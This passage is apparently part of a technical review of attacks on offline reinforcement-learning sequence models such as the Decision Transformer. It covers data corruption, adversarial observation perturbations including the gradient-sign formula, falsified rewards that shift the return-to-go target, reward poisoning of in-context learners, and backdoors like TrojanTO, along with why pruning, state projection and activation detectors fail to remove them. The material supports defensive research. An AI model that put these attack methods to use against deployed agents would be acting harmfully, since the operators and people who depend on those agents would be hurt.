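RDT starts correcting labels halfway through training, because before then the model flags too many correct ones. In the action-corruption test, 80% to 90% of the labels flagged at that point were corrupt, so some correct labels are still overwritten. RDT never corrects states. When Xu and colleagues trained the model to predict states, it performed worse on the simulated-hand tasks and on Franka Kitchen, where a state has 60 components and an action only 9.

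In the experiments, RDT corrected actions only in the runs with corrupt actions, and rewards only in the runs with corrupt rewards. This setup favours RDT, because a real user often would not know which part of the data was wrong and might gain less.

### Results of the hardened model

The main comparison uses nine small datasets: 10% of each of the three locomotion datasets, three Franka Kitchen datasets, and 1% of the expert data for three tasks with a simulated hand (door, hammer and relocate). The sampled hand datasets have only 50 episodes each.

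Xu and colleagues also test what they call adversarial corruption. They train an IQL agent on clean data, then change 30% of the states or actions, within the same limits as before, so as to lower the agent's Q-values as far as possible. For rewards, they simply reverse the sign of 30% of them. The mean scores over the nine datasets are:

| Corrupted element | Type | Behaviour cloning | RIQL | Decision Transformer | RDT |
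|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | random | 27.2 | 25.4 | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| States | adversarial | 31.2 | 32.0 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Actions | random | 26.6 | 28.0 | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| Actions | adversarial | 6.3 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| Rewards | random | 38.9 | 34.7 | 50.9 | 63.5 |
| Rewards | adversarial | 38.9 | 39.2 | 54.7 | 61.5 |

Averaged over all six rows, RDT scores 56.0, which is 29% higher than the Decision Transformer's 43.4. The gain is largest for adversarial actions, where RDT more than doubles the score. Under random corruption, RDT was the best method in 24 of the 27 combinations of dataset and corrupted element. RDT took only about 5% longer to train than the Decision Transformer.

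Xu and colleagues added the techniques one at a time to a Decision Transformer that also predicts rewards, and each one helped on the three tasks they tried. Gaussian weighting generally helped most, especially with corrupt rewards, but no single technique did as well as the complete RDT. Removing one technique at a time from RDT led to the same conclusion. Gaussian weighting does less for behaviour cloning, raising its mean score only from 31.1 to 33.7 under random corruption and from 25.5 to 27.7 under adversarial corruption.

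After training on data with random errors in states, actions and rewards, RDT also kept its performance on Franka Kitchen and the hand tasks when observations were noisy at deployment. The Decision Transformer and RIQL lost much more performance as this noise grew. RORL, an offline method designed for noisy observations, failed because its training data were corrupt. A harder version of the test drew 50 noisy copies of each state and used the one that most changed the action of a separately trained IQL policy. Because this noise was not aimed at RDT, and RDT's performance on the locomotion tasks still needs work, the test is only limited evidence about an attacker who targets RDT itself.

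### How general is the advantage of sequence models?

The adversarial corruption was designed to lower the value estimates of an IQL agent, so the same changes may not be the most harmful ones for a sequence model, which predicts actions. The Decision Transformer scored slightly higher with adversarial states than with random ones, and higher with adversarial rewards too. So did RIQL, which suggests that the corruption was not close to the worst case even for value-based learning.

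The reward corruption is particularly mild for a return-conditioned model. If the rewards within each episode are equal, reversing the signs of 30% of them reduces a return of 3,000 to about 1,200 and a return of 1,000 to about 400. The better episode still ranks higher. An attacker who wanted to mislead the model would try to reverse that ranking.

The Decision Transformer's advantage over RIQL also depends on the dataset, even when data are scarce. With 2% of the medium locomotion data, RIQL averaged 35.1 and the Decision Transformer 34.8. With 2% of the expert data, the Decision Transformer averaged 32.3 and RIQL 27.6, although RIQL was slightly ahead when rewards were corrupt. RIQL also scored higher on a simulated trading task. RDT had the best average in all three tests, so the evidence is stronger for its techniques than for the unmodified Decision Transformer.

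*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping group of researchers, is less favourable to both. It tested CQL, IQL, RIQL, the Decision Transformer and RDT on the nine small datasets and the three full locomotion datasets. For random state noise on the small datasets, its figures for RIQL and the two sequence models are identical to the earlier paper's, so they are not independent evidence. The new evidence comes mainly from corrupting the state, action and reward of the same steps.

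With random errors of this kind, the Decision Transformer averaged 32.0 on the three hand tasks, compared with 40.0 for IQL and 55.2 for RIQL. The datasets for these tasks are very small, and the earlier results had favoured sequence models on such datasets. With adversarial errors, RDT averaged 41.7 over all twelve datasets, while the unmodified Decision Transformer averaged 47.8. Most of that gap comes from the relocate task, where RDT scored 4.7 and the Decision Transformer 54.5, but RDT is still about two points behind when that task is excluded.

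This conflicts with the earlier paper, in which RDT roughly doubled the Decision Transformer's score on Franka Kitchen and the hand tasks when states, actions and rewards all had adversarial errors. In Liu and colleagues' results, the two models tie on Franka Kitchen. The two papers may have corrupted the data differently. Corrupting 30% of states, actions and rewards independently puts at least one error in about 66% of the steps, whereas corrupting whole steps at the same rate affects only 30%. It is unclear whether this explains the disagreement.

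Liu and colleagues also found that sequence models failed when the corrupt steps were deleted from the locomotion data. This weakness is specific to sequence models, which need complete trajectories. Liu and colleagues' method, ADG, repairs the corrupt steps instead. One diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, finds steps that do not fit their neighbours, and another reconstructs them. On data with random state noise, ADG raised the Decision Transformer's mean score from 45.0 to 58.3.

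Corruption seems to account for only part of the gap between the two kinds of agent. After the same repair, RIQL's score in that test rose from 24.7 to 40.2, still below the 45.0 that the Decision Transformer scored on unrepaired data. CQL scored about zero on the hand tasks both before and after repair. The value-based agents seem to have trouble learning from so little data, whether or not it is corrupt.

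Value-based methods can also be made more robust to corrupted data without becoming sequence models. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, changed only how IQL's value network is optimised. On the full locomotion datasets with 30% corruption, IQL's mean score rose from 34.5 to 44.4 with random errors and from 22.5 to 36.0 with adversarial ones. These scores are not comparable with the Decision Transformer's, because when Xu and Chen corrupted a state, they did not corrupt the copy stored as the previous step's next state. In *Drift Q-Learning* (2026), the value-based method of that name became the strongest of those compared on a maze task once 40% of the collected actions were random.

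### Architecture or training objective?

To test whether the transformer itself explains the robustness, Xu and colleagues gave the policy networks of RIQL and UWMSG the same transformer as the Decision Transformer. RIQL improved considerably, especially on the hand tasks, while UWMSG did not, and neither outperformed RDT.

The architecture therefore explains some of the difference, but the test cannot show how much, because the value networks were unchanged and still learned from corrupt next states. RDT also has three extra protections, so the unmodified Decision Transformer would be a fairer comparison.

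Behaviour cloning, which has neither a transformer nor a return input, averaged 31.1 under random corruption of the nine small datasets. This was slightly above RIQL's 29.3 and far above CQL and UWMSG, which both scored below 4. Avoiding value estimates therefore seems to prevent the worst failures on small datasets. The Decision Transformer averaged 45.1, and something other than avoiding value estimates must explain its advantage over behaviour cloning.

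The cause depends on the task. On Franka Kitchen, a longer history helped and the requested return mattered little. On the locomotion tasks, the return mattered more and the history less. Larger transformers did better on both sets of tasks. But a transformer with a return input is not always robust. DeFog is one, and it averaged 18.8 on Franka Kitchen under random corruption, below the 25.3 of behaviour cloning. Testing the two-layer return-conditioned network from *RvS* on the same corrupt data would help to separate these causes.

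### Why resistance to noise does not imply resistance to a backdoor

A model trained with squared error learns the average label for each kind of input. Suppose the correct torque in some situation is 0.2, and 30% of the labels carry random noise between −0.5 and 0.5. The noise averages to zero, so the expected label is still 0.2. Over 100 similar records, the average is typically off by about 0.016, and more data reduces the error.

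Suppose instead that 1% of the records contain a trigger and all of them have the label 1. The average label is 1 with the trigger and 0.2 without it. A network that can detect the trigger reduces its loss by learning both averages. Far fewer labels are wrong than in the noise example, but the wrong labels are all 1 and always occur with the trigger. More data of the same kind only makes the backdoor easier to learn. A filter that looks for high losses also catches fewer of the triggered records once the model has learned to predict their labels.

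The adversarial action results fit this explanation. The attack corrupted the same share of labels as random noise, with the same maximum change to each, but consistently pushed them towards actions with low estimated value. The Decision Transformer's score fell from 38.5 to 22.1, and behaviour cloning's fell from 26.6 to 6.3. Some of the extra harm may come from larger errors, because optimised changes tend to reach the permitted limit, while random ones average half of it.

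The share of corrupt data is a poor measure of danger, even when the attack uses no trigger. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports that small changes to 1% of a dataset can reduce an agent's performance by 90%. The attack groups similar steps, finds rare sequences of behaviour, and alters them until they disappear from the data. The paper's theory concerns errors in Q-values, so it does not show that a sequence model's performance would fall as much.

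Corruption benchmarks would also miss a backdoor, because they measure the return on ordinary inputs, where agents poisoned with BAFFLE perform almost normally.

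## Tampering with inputs at deployment

An attacker who cannot change the training data or the weights may still be able to falsify the trained agent's inputs. All agents take observations as input, and researchers have attacked those since 2017. A return-conditioned sequence model also takes a return-to-go, which depends on the rewards reported during the episode, so false rewards can still affect the model after training. We found no published attack on the return-to-go, and studies disagree about how closely these models follow it.

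### False observations

In an observation attack, the attacker changes the agent's sensor readings but not the true state. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) gives the example of faint noise in a robot's camera image of an object that has not moved. The attacker usually has a budget ε, which limits how much any one number in the observation may change.

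Huang, Papernot and colleagues, and separately Behzadan and Munir, published early work on such attacks in 2017. The first attacks, according to *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), applied the fast gradient sign method to the state at every step:

ŝ = s + ε sign(∇ₛ L)

Here L is a loss that grows as the agent's preferred action becomes less attractive, and its gradient gives the direction to move each number in the state to increase L. Suppose a Q-learning agent prefers action A to action B by 0.5, and the observation has 100 numbers. Moving any one of them by 0.01 changes that gap by 0.01. If all 100 move by this amount in random directions, the changes mostly cancel out and the gap typically moves by about 0.1. If the attacker moves each one in the harmful direction, the gap shrinks by 1 and the agent switches to B. The same method works on a policy-gradient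 agent, where it lowers the probability of the preferred action.

Later attacks plan further ahead or need less access. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) describes an attack that uses a Q-function to choose the perturbation, another that trains a separate adversarial policy, and a third that plans a sequence of bad actions and then perturbs the observations to induce them. *SEBA* (2025) attacks agents that take images as input, including value-based Atari agents, by querying them instead of reading their weights. It can also steer one component of a continuous action into a chosen range, an easier goal than TrojanTO's goal of an exact value for every joint.

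These methods should also work on sequence models, because an attacker who has the weights can compute gradients through a transformer too. If an attack needs a Q-function, the attacker would have to train one separately, since a Decision Transformer has none.

### What the context window changes

Old states stay in the context window, so an attacker could choose a change that has little effect now but combines with later changes. If the attacker alters every state in a 20-step window, the final action depends on 20 altered states instead of one, although older states probably have less influence.

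The window could also protect the model. If the attacker can alter only one observation in 20, the other 19 states are accurate and may outweigh the false one. This protection disappears if the attacker alters every observation, because after 20 steps the window contains no accurate states.

The consistency of perturbations over time probably matters as well. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* argues that perturbations computed separately at each step do little to lower the total return, because they do not push the agent in a consistent direction. Its attack uses the episode's history to make them consistent. A sequence model might average out inconsistent perturbations, much as it tolerates noise, but consistent ones could accumulate in its context window.

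Few studies have directly tested input tampering against sequence models. Xu and colleagues tested the Robust Decision Transformer with noisy observations, but they used a different agent to choose the worst noise. In 2024, Takano, Kera and Kawamoto studied noise in Decision Transformers that play Atari games. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025), Tang, Cheng and Kumar count both studies as work on corrupted data and describe adversarial robustness in sequence models as largely unexplored. In no known test has an attacker optimised false observations against a sequence model's own gradients, so it is unknown whether the model's context window helps the attacker or the defender more.

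### False rewards after training

A deployed Q-learning agent with fixed weights chooses its action from the state alone, so false rewards can no longer affect it. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) suggest in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* that this is why research on reward poisoning has focused on training.

A sequence model is different because the program that runs it subtracts each reported reward from the target return. Suppose a user requests a return of 3,600 from a robot that earns 3 per step. After 20 steps, the remaining target should be 3,600 − 60 = 3,540. If an attacker makes the program report 53 per step instead, the remaining target is 3,600 − 1,060 = 2,540. The model is then asked for a mediocre episode, even though the attacker hasn't changed its observations or weights.

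The false total also lasts longer than a false observation. Even if the attacker stops after 20 steps, every later target in the episode is 1,000 too low, because the program never corrects the sum. The same false reports do more damage late in the episode. Between steps 880 and 900, they would lower the remaining target from 900 to −100, a value that might not occur anywhere in the training data.

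An attacker can also raise the target, for example to 4,540 by reporting a reward of −47 per step for the first 20 steps. Rawat points out that training does not constrain what a model does when the requested return is far above any in the data. The effect of a low target is more predictable, because the model has probably seen episodes with that return and should imitate them. The damage is then limited to the worst behaviour in the dataset, so an attacker could do more harm if the dataset records an agent's early failures than if it contains only competent episodes.

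Changing the target return before the episode starts has a similar effect and takes only one edit. Falsifying rewards may be easier on a real robot, where a program often computes the reward from sensor readings. If the reward depends on speed, for example, a false speed reading changes both the state and the return-to-go.

Simple range checks would catch the crude version of this attack. If real rewards never exceed 6, a reported reward of 53 is wrong. An attacker who stays within that limit can add only 3 per step, so shifting the target by 1,000 takes about 333 steps.

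### Do the models follow the return input?

The attack works only if the model responds to the return it is given as input. Chen and colleagues found a high correlation between requested and achieved returns in the original Decision Transformer. Later, however, *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reported that the standard model cannot match its target return, and Yang and Zhang found almost no response to the target on HalfCheetah. On such a task, the false rewards in the example might have no effect.

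*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) found that the Decision Transformer performed steadily on three Walker2d datasets even when the target return exceeded every return in the data. The two-layer network from *RvS* was also steady on two of them, but its performance dropped sharply on the third, medium-replay, where most episodes have low returns.

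Attention may let the Decision Transformer ignore a return token that looks unfamiliar. Researchers tested this by joining the return and the state into a single token, so that the model could not ignore one without the other. The modified model followed the target much more closely, and its performance fell quickly once the target left the range of the data. This suggests that ignoring unfamiliar targets partly protects the ordinary Decision Transformer. The evidence is weaker for targets that are too low, because they stay within the range of the data and look familiar.

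Nguyen and colleagues also propose a training method that could limit the damage from inflated targets. It adds a positive random amount to the returns of the best episodes and still trains the model to output their recorded actions. The model learns to treat an impossibly high target like a high but achievable one. Combined with giving more weight to good episodes, this improved the RvS network by 18% and the Decision Transformer by 8% on the locomotion tasks. The method does not help against a falsely low target, because the model is supposed to follow low targets.

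Wang (2026), in *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob*, examined which return tokens matter. He trained Decision Transformers on two public collections of ratings, MovieLens for films and MyAnimeList for anime, to predict the genre of the next item in a user's history. The return was the sum of the next 20 normalised ratings. He then replaced the most recent returns in the 20-step window with a single low or high value and measured how much the predictions changed. On MovieLens, the share of crime films changed as follows:

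| Return tokens replaced | Change in share of crime films (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 19.9 |
| 15 | 22.7 |
| 20 | 23.6 |

On MyAnimeList, replacing all 20 tokens changed the share of drama by only 0.03 points, and no genre's share changed by more than 0.3 points. This may be because the state already reveals much of the return there, so the model gains little from a separate return input. A small network could predict 75.5% of the variation in returns from the state on MyAnimeList, compared with 50.5% on MovieLens.

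If a deployed model behaved like the MovieLens one, a single false reward would have little immediate effect, because it would change only the newest return token. The effect would grow as more return tokens with the false offset entered the window, even if the attacker had stopped. Changing the initial target would shift every return token from the start.

The audit is only indirect evidence for this. Wang tested single predictions on recorded histories and notes that this differs from normal deployment, where each action affects what happens next. He also gave all the replaced tokens the same value, whereas an attacker who falsifies rewards would produce a falling sequence. The choice of crime films was exploratory, and that genre showed the largest response.

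*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the returns also reveal the rewards, since each reward is the difference between one return-to-go and the next. A sudden change in reward can signal an important event that the state does not show. In the example, the return-to-go would fall by 53 per step instead of 3, and the model might react to this jump as well as to the lower target.

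SlimDT removes the return tokens from the transformer's sequence. This shortens the sequence by a third, but the model still receives the return. One version combines it with each state before the transformer, and the other uses it to adjust the transformer's output. The program still subtracts reported rewards from the return at deployment, so an attacker who tampers with those rewards can still change the model's input.

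It might even make the attack easier. Like the modified model of Nguyen and colleagues, the first version mixes the return into the state, which may make the return harder to ignore. The second version, which worked best on the locomotion tasks, makes an adjustment at each step using only the current return, so a false target could take full effect at once, without first filling the window. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

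Better control therefore also makes a model more vulnerable to tampering. Yang and Zhang designed Q-Align DT to follow the requested return closely, and they could use it for a task in which HalfCheetah runs at different speeds by changing only that input. A model that follows legitimate requests more reliably should also follow falsified ones more reliably.

### Reward poisoning of in-context learners

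The closest experiments concern the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which also reads rewards after training while its weights stay fixed. It uses in-context learning to predict the best action from a list of states, actions and rewards from the current task. DPT is not return-conditioned, because it receives no target return. During training on many related tasks, a program with full knowledge of each task supplies the best action for DPT to predict.

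In Sasnauskas and colleagues' attack, the model receives a false reward on a fraction of the steps (40% in the main tests). The attacker sees the true rewards and learns by trial and error which changes reduce the model's true return the most. A penalty discourages changes beyond a set budget.

The first tests of this attack used bandits, the simplest kind of decision task, with five actions and no states. Each action has an average reward between 0 and 1, and the attacker adds a fixed amount to each action's reward on the poisoned steps. Suppose the best action averages 0.9 and the next best 0.4. Subtracting 2 from the best action's reward on 40% of the steps lowers its apparent average to 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A learner that relies on averages then switches to the second action and earns 0.5 less per step on average.

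The defence, AT-DPT, trains the model and the attackers together. In each round, 200 attackers poison 200 tasks, the model learns to predict the best action from the poisoned records, and the attackers then improve. In the example, the best action's rewards would cluster around 0.9 and −1.1. No action in this family of tasks has a true average below 0, so the model can learn that the lower cluster is probably false.

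The table shows regret over 500 steps, which is the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Thompson sampling and UCB are standard bandit algorithms, and each has a variant designed for corrupted rewards.

| Algorithm | Attacker trained against it | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
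| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Corruption-robust UCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

The attack multiplied DPT's regret by about five. Adversarial training removed most of the damage but made performance on clean tasks slightly worse. The adversarially trained model, AT-DPT, did worse than most of the others under random attacks, probably because it had adapted to purposeful attacks. Its result against trained attackers may slightly overstate its robustness, because those attackers had trained against a different copy of AT-DPT.

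A stronger attacker, which adjusted its false rewards to the history of the episode, defeated this defence, raising AT-DPT's regret to 88.1, close to the 97.9 of the undefended DPT. Training against the stronger attacker reduced that regret to 37.1 but raised the regret on clean tasks to 21.3. The defence's success therefore depends heavily on training against the right kind of attacker.

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested agents in a small grid with two goals, worth 1 and 2. DPT's average reward fell from 306.8 to 143.5 under attack, while AT-DPT's fell from 267.4 to 242.2. The average reward of a Q-learning agent that was still learning in the poisoned grid barely fell, from 225.6 to 224.7. However, this agent had 100 episodes to learn, and its attackers had trained for only 5 rounds instead of 300, so the comparison does not show that Q-learning is safer.

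DPT treats a low reward as evidence against an action, so its attacker lowers the rewards of good actions. A Decision Transformer instead subtracts each reward from its target return, so an attacker could lower the target by raising the reported reward for any action. AT-DPT's results show that reading rewards at deployment can be a serious weakness, but not how much performance a Decision Transformer would lose.

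The defence would not transfer easily either, because training a Decision Transformer to output the best action despite false returns would teach it to ignore requests for low returns, including legitimate ones. That may be acceptable to a user who always wants the highest return.

### Opponents stronger than those in the data

A sequence model can also fail when all its inputs are accurate but an opponent plays better than the opponents in the training data. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small game. The agent chooses between two actions, and the opponent then replies. After the first action, the opponent has three replies, one of which gives the agent 6 and another 0. After the second, it has two replies, which give the agent 6 and 1. The second action is safer because it guarantees at least 1.

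Suppose both players chose at random in the recorded games, and the agent got a return of 6 in a third of the games where it took the first action and half of those where it took the second. A model asked for a return of 6 therefore takes the first action 40% of the time. Against an opponent who always picks the worst reply for the agent, it averages 0.6 instead of 1. The data do not show that the high returns came from the opponent's weak replies.

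Value-based agents share this weakness. The first action has the higher average return in these data, so an ordinary Q-learner would always choose it and get 0 against the strong opponent. ESPER, which Paster and colleagues proposed to correct for lucky outcomes, conditions on average returns and makes the same mistake.

The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (ARDT) replaces each return-to-go in the data with the return that the agent could still secure against the best replies:

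Q(s, a) = min over ā of [ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The opponent's reply ā minimises the value, and the agent's next action a′ maximises it. In the small game, every record of the first action now has a return of 0 and every record of the second has a return of 1, so requesting a high return leads to the second action.

ARDT estimates these values with expectile regression, which weights errors in one direction more heavily than in the other. To approximate a minimum, it weights overestimates by 0.99 and underestimates by 0.01. If half the outcomes are 6 and half are 1, the estimate e satisfies 0.99(e − 1) = 0.01(6 − e), so e = 1.05. Equal weights would give the average, 3.5. The estimates cover only replies in the data, so ARDT cannot prepare the agent for a strong reply that is missing from it.

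Tang and colleagues first tested ARDT on three small games with complete data, and it reached the best guaranteed return in all of them. In the first game, an ordinary Decision Transformer also did well if the user requested 1, the best guaranteed return. The same request failed in a gambling game where one action always returns 1 and another returns either 1 or −6, as the opponent chooses. A model asked for 1 splits its choices between the two actions, and an even split averages −2.5 against an opponent that always chooses −6.

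On Connect Four, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the models moved first and trained on a mixture of weak and strong play. The table gives their average results against opponents who made the best move in a given share of turns and otherwise moved at random:

| Opponent | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% optimal | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% optimal | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
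| 70% optimal | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% optimal | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

ARDT did best against imperfect opponents but lost every game against a perfect one, even though the first player can always win Connect Four with perfect play.

The third test used simulated robots on which an opponent exerted extra force. Tang and colleagues measured the worst result against eight opponents on nine datasets. ARDT beat the Decision Transformer on eight of the nine datasets, with the largest gain on a Hopper dataset (477.9 against 112.1), but it was the best of the three methods on only five. When the models could also see the opponent's past actions, ARDT beat the Decision Transformer on only four datasets. One likely reason is that robot episodes are long and the minimax values spread back through them only partway during training.

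Tang and colleagues compared only sequence models, so their results do not show whether these models perform better or worse against strong opponents than value-based agents. ARDT also does not protect the reward input. Its program still subtracts reported rewards from the target, so the false rewards in the earlier example would lower its target in the same way.

### When chance and an opponent combine

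ARDT can overestimate an action's value when chance also affects the outcome. Its estimate of the agent's best next action takes the highest value that follows, whether it came from the agent's choice or from luck. Tang, Cheng and Kumar show the problem in a game with two safe actions that each return 8 and a third, risky action. If the opponent gives the stronger of its two replies to the risky action, the agent has a 90% chance of reaching a state worth at most 5 and a 10% chance of reaching one worth up to 15. The risky action is therefore worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, less than 8. ARDT can value it at up to 15, as if the lucky state were certain, and so choose it.

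Their method, the Conservative Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (CART), separates chance from choice. It averages over the possible next states before taking the opponent's minimum:

Q(s, a) = min over ā of E[ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

E is the average over chance outcomes. Taking this average gives the risky action its correct value of 6, so the model learns to prefer the safe actions. ARDT's original definition also included the average, but the practical algorithm did not.

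The omission does not always matter. Tang, Marques and colleagues found that in a random version of their first small game, ARDT averaged about 0.9 with suitable settings, compared with 0.49 for the Decision Transformer and 0.11 for ESPER. CART's correction matters most when a rare outcome is worth far more than the usual one. CART had the highest average worst-case return across five synthetic games, but the data for those games covered every possible sequence of play. Its performance on incomplete data, such as recordings of a robot, is unknown.

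## Backdoor defences tested on sequence models

Ordinary testing usually misses a backdoor, so users who download a trained model have to inspect its internal signals, filter its inputs or change its weights. Dai and colleagues tried five such defences against TrojanTO, their attack on already trained models. Fine-tuning on ten clean episodes worked best, but the trigger still produced outputs close to the attacker's target action. Pruning and state projection badly damaged the model, and two detectors mostly missed the trigger.

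All five tests used the Decision Transformer, one random seed and one target action, which set every joint to its upper limit. They cover at most three tasks (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d), and the fine-tuning results come from HalfCheetah alone. Targets at either end of the action range are the easiest to implant. They are probably also the hardest to remove, because an output that overshoots still counts as a hit. The defences might do better against a target inside the action range. On the other hand, the attacker in these tests did not prepare for the defences, and a real attacker might.

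### Pruning

Pruning removes neurons in the hope that the backdoor relies on some that normal behaviour does not need. Dai and colleagues chose the neurons in two ways. Magnitude-based pruning removes neurons whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values, and requires only the model. Activation-based pruning removes neurons whose output changes most between clean and triggered inputs, so the defender must already have examples of the trigger, which few real defenders would have.

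The table gives attack success first and benign performance second, after pruning:

| Share removed | By activation | By magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.920 / 0.674 | 1.000 / 0.663 |
| 2% | 0.667 / 0.760 | 1.000 / 0.804 |
| 5% | 0.573 / 0.407 | 1.000 / 0.503 |
| 10% | 0.573 / 0.438 | 1.000 / 0.558 |
| 20% | 0.333 / 0.379 | 1.000 / 0.290 |

Removing a fifth of the neurons by magnitude cut benign performance from 0.802 to 0.290, but the attack still succeeded every time, as it had before pruning. A likely reason is that the attack's target is easier to hit than the torques needed for walking. Those must be precise, and even slight damage to the network can spoil them, whereas a triggered output only has to reach the limit. If the attacker trained the model to produce outputs well beyond the limit, they could shrink after pruning and still reach it. A target of 0.3 on every joint would leave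 no such margin, so the same pruning might well make the attack miss.

Dai and colleagues write that activation-based pruning reduces attack success slightly, which understates a fall from 1.000 to 0.333. The scores appear to be averages over the three tasks. Values of 0.667 and 0.333 would result if the backdoor disappeared completely on one or two tasks and remained fully effective on the rest. Separate results for each task would show whether this happened. Pruning also greatly reduced benign performance, from 0.723 to 0.379 at the 20% rate.

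Small differences between the rows mean little. The experiment used one seed, so the model's performance before pruning should be the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.628 to 0.882. Either the evaluation is noisy or each row uses a newly backdoored model.

Based on these results, Dai and colleagues suggest that backdoors in continuous action spaces may differ from those in classifiers. They did not prune a classifier or a discrete-action agent for comparison, so the experiment cannot settle this. They also do not describe any further training after pruning, which might have restored some of the lost performance.

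### State projection

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues proposed the second defence in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It filters the model's inputs without changing the model. The defender needs some clean states from the environment and control over the program that passes observations to the model.

The defender first applies singular value decomposition to the clean states. This standard technique finds the directions along which the data vary most. The defender keeps the first d directions, which span the "safe subspace", and replaces every incoming state with the nearest point in it:

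ŝ = U Uᵀ s

The columns of U are the d directions. Suppose a robot has two sensors that give nearly equal readings in all clean states, such as (3, 3). The defender keeps one direction, the line on which the two readings are equal. A trigger that adds 1 to the first reading and subtracts 1 from the second produces (4, 2), which the projection turns back into (3, 3). If the trigger instead adds 1 to both readings, the result is (4, 4), which is already on the line, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

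The defence can be proved safe if every clean state s lies in the safe subspace and the trigger δ is perpendicular to it. Projection then removes the trigger and leaves the state unchanged, U Uᵀ(s + δ) = s, so the backdoored model behaves normally. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger is. If the trigger lies partly in the subspace, however, part of it gets through, and if clean states lie partly outside, the filter distorts them. In the example, a clean reading of (2, 4) from a robot that is starting to tip over becomes (3, 3), and the model no longer receives any sign of the tilt.

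Dai and colleagues tried 5, 8 and 10 directions, estimated from 10, 50, 100 or all of the clean trajectories. With 5 or 8 directions, the attack never succeeded. With 10 directions, it succeeded in 9% to 33% of episodes. But in all twelve settings, benign performance fell from at least 0.799 to at most 0.161, which makes the robot useless even without a trigger.

Their explanation is that the safe-subspace assumption probably fails in continuous state spaces, so the projection discards critical information along with the trigger. More data did not help. With 10 directions, benign performance was 0.124 when the defender used ten trajectories and 0.049 with all available trajectories, which suggests that the subspace itself was unsuitable rather than badly estimated.

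A state has 11 dimensions on Hopper and 17 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so keeping 10 directions discards one dimension on Hopper and seven on the other two tasks. If the published figures weight the three tasks equally, Hopper's benign performance in these settings was at most 3 × 0.161 = 0.48, so discarding one dimension reduced it by more than half. The technique ranks directions by how much the states vary along them, and a direction with little variation can evidently still matter for balance.

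The perpendicularity assumption also looks wrong for this attack, because TrojanTO shifts three ordinary sensor readings that also vary across clean states. A subspace large enough to preserve those readings will preserve some of the trigger. A workable compromise may exist between 11 and 16 directions on the two larger tasks, but nobody has reported testing that range. Applying the same filter to a clean Decision Transformer would show how much of the damage is unrelated to the backdoor. Fine-tuning the model on projected states might reduce that damage, since it never saw such states in training.

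### Detecting the trigger from the model's activations

The remaining two defences that failed are detectors. They use the model's activations, the numbers that its neurons output, to decide whether an input is suspicious. Spectral detection requires access to these activations and a supply of clean data. The defender works out the main pattern of the activations on clean inputs and flags any input that deviates from it by more than a threshold. The table gives the share of triggered inputs caught first and the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged second:

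| Threshold | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.01 / 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| 2.5 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

On HalfCheetah, a threshold of 2.0 catches every triggered input but also flags 3% of the clean ones. In an episode of 1,000 steps with one trigger, the defender would get one true alarm and about 30 false ones. That many false alarms might be acceptable if the response is mild, such as a brief switch to a simple backup controller, but not if each alarm stops the robot.

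The drop from 1.00 to 0.00 between thresholds of 2.0 and 2.5 means that practically all triggered inputs deviated by an amount in that range. A threshold of 2.5 would have caught none of them. On Hopper and Walker2d, the detector usually flagged clean inputs more often than triggered ones, so lowering the threshold further would mostly add false alarms. Dai and colleagues call the method impractical because its detection rate varies so much with the task and the threshold. A defender without an example of the trigger cannot find out which threshold works.

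Activation clustering sorts activations into groups and treats a group that stands apart as poisoned. In this test, it flagged none of the inputs that contained the trigger, so its precision and recall were both zero.

Dai and colleagues attribute this to how sequence models take input. States, actions and returns-to-go enter as separate tokens, and activations differ far more between these three types than between clean and triggered states. Suppose one activation is about 10 for state tokens, 0 for action tokens and −10 for return tokens, and the trigger raises the state activation to 11. An algorithm that looks for two groups will split the tokens by type and put clean and triggered states together.

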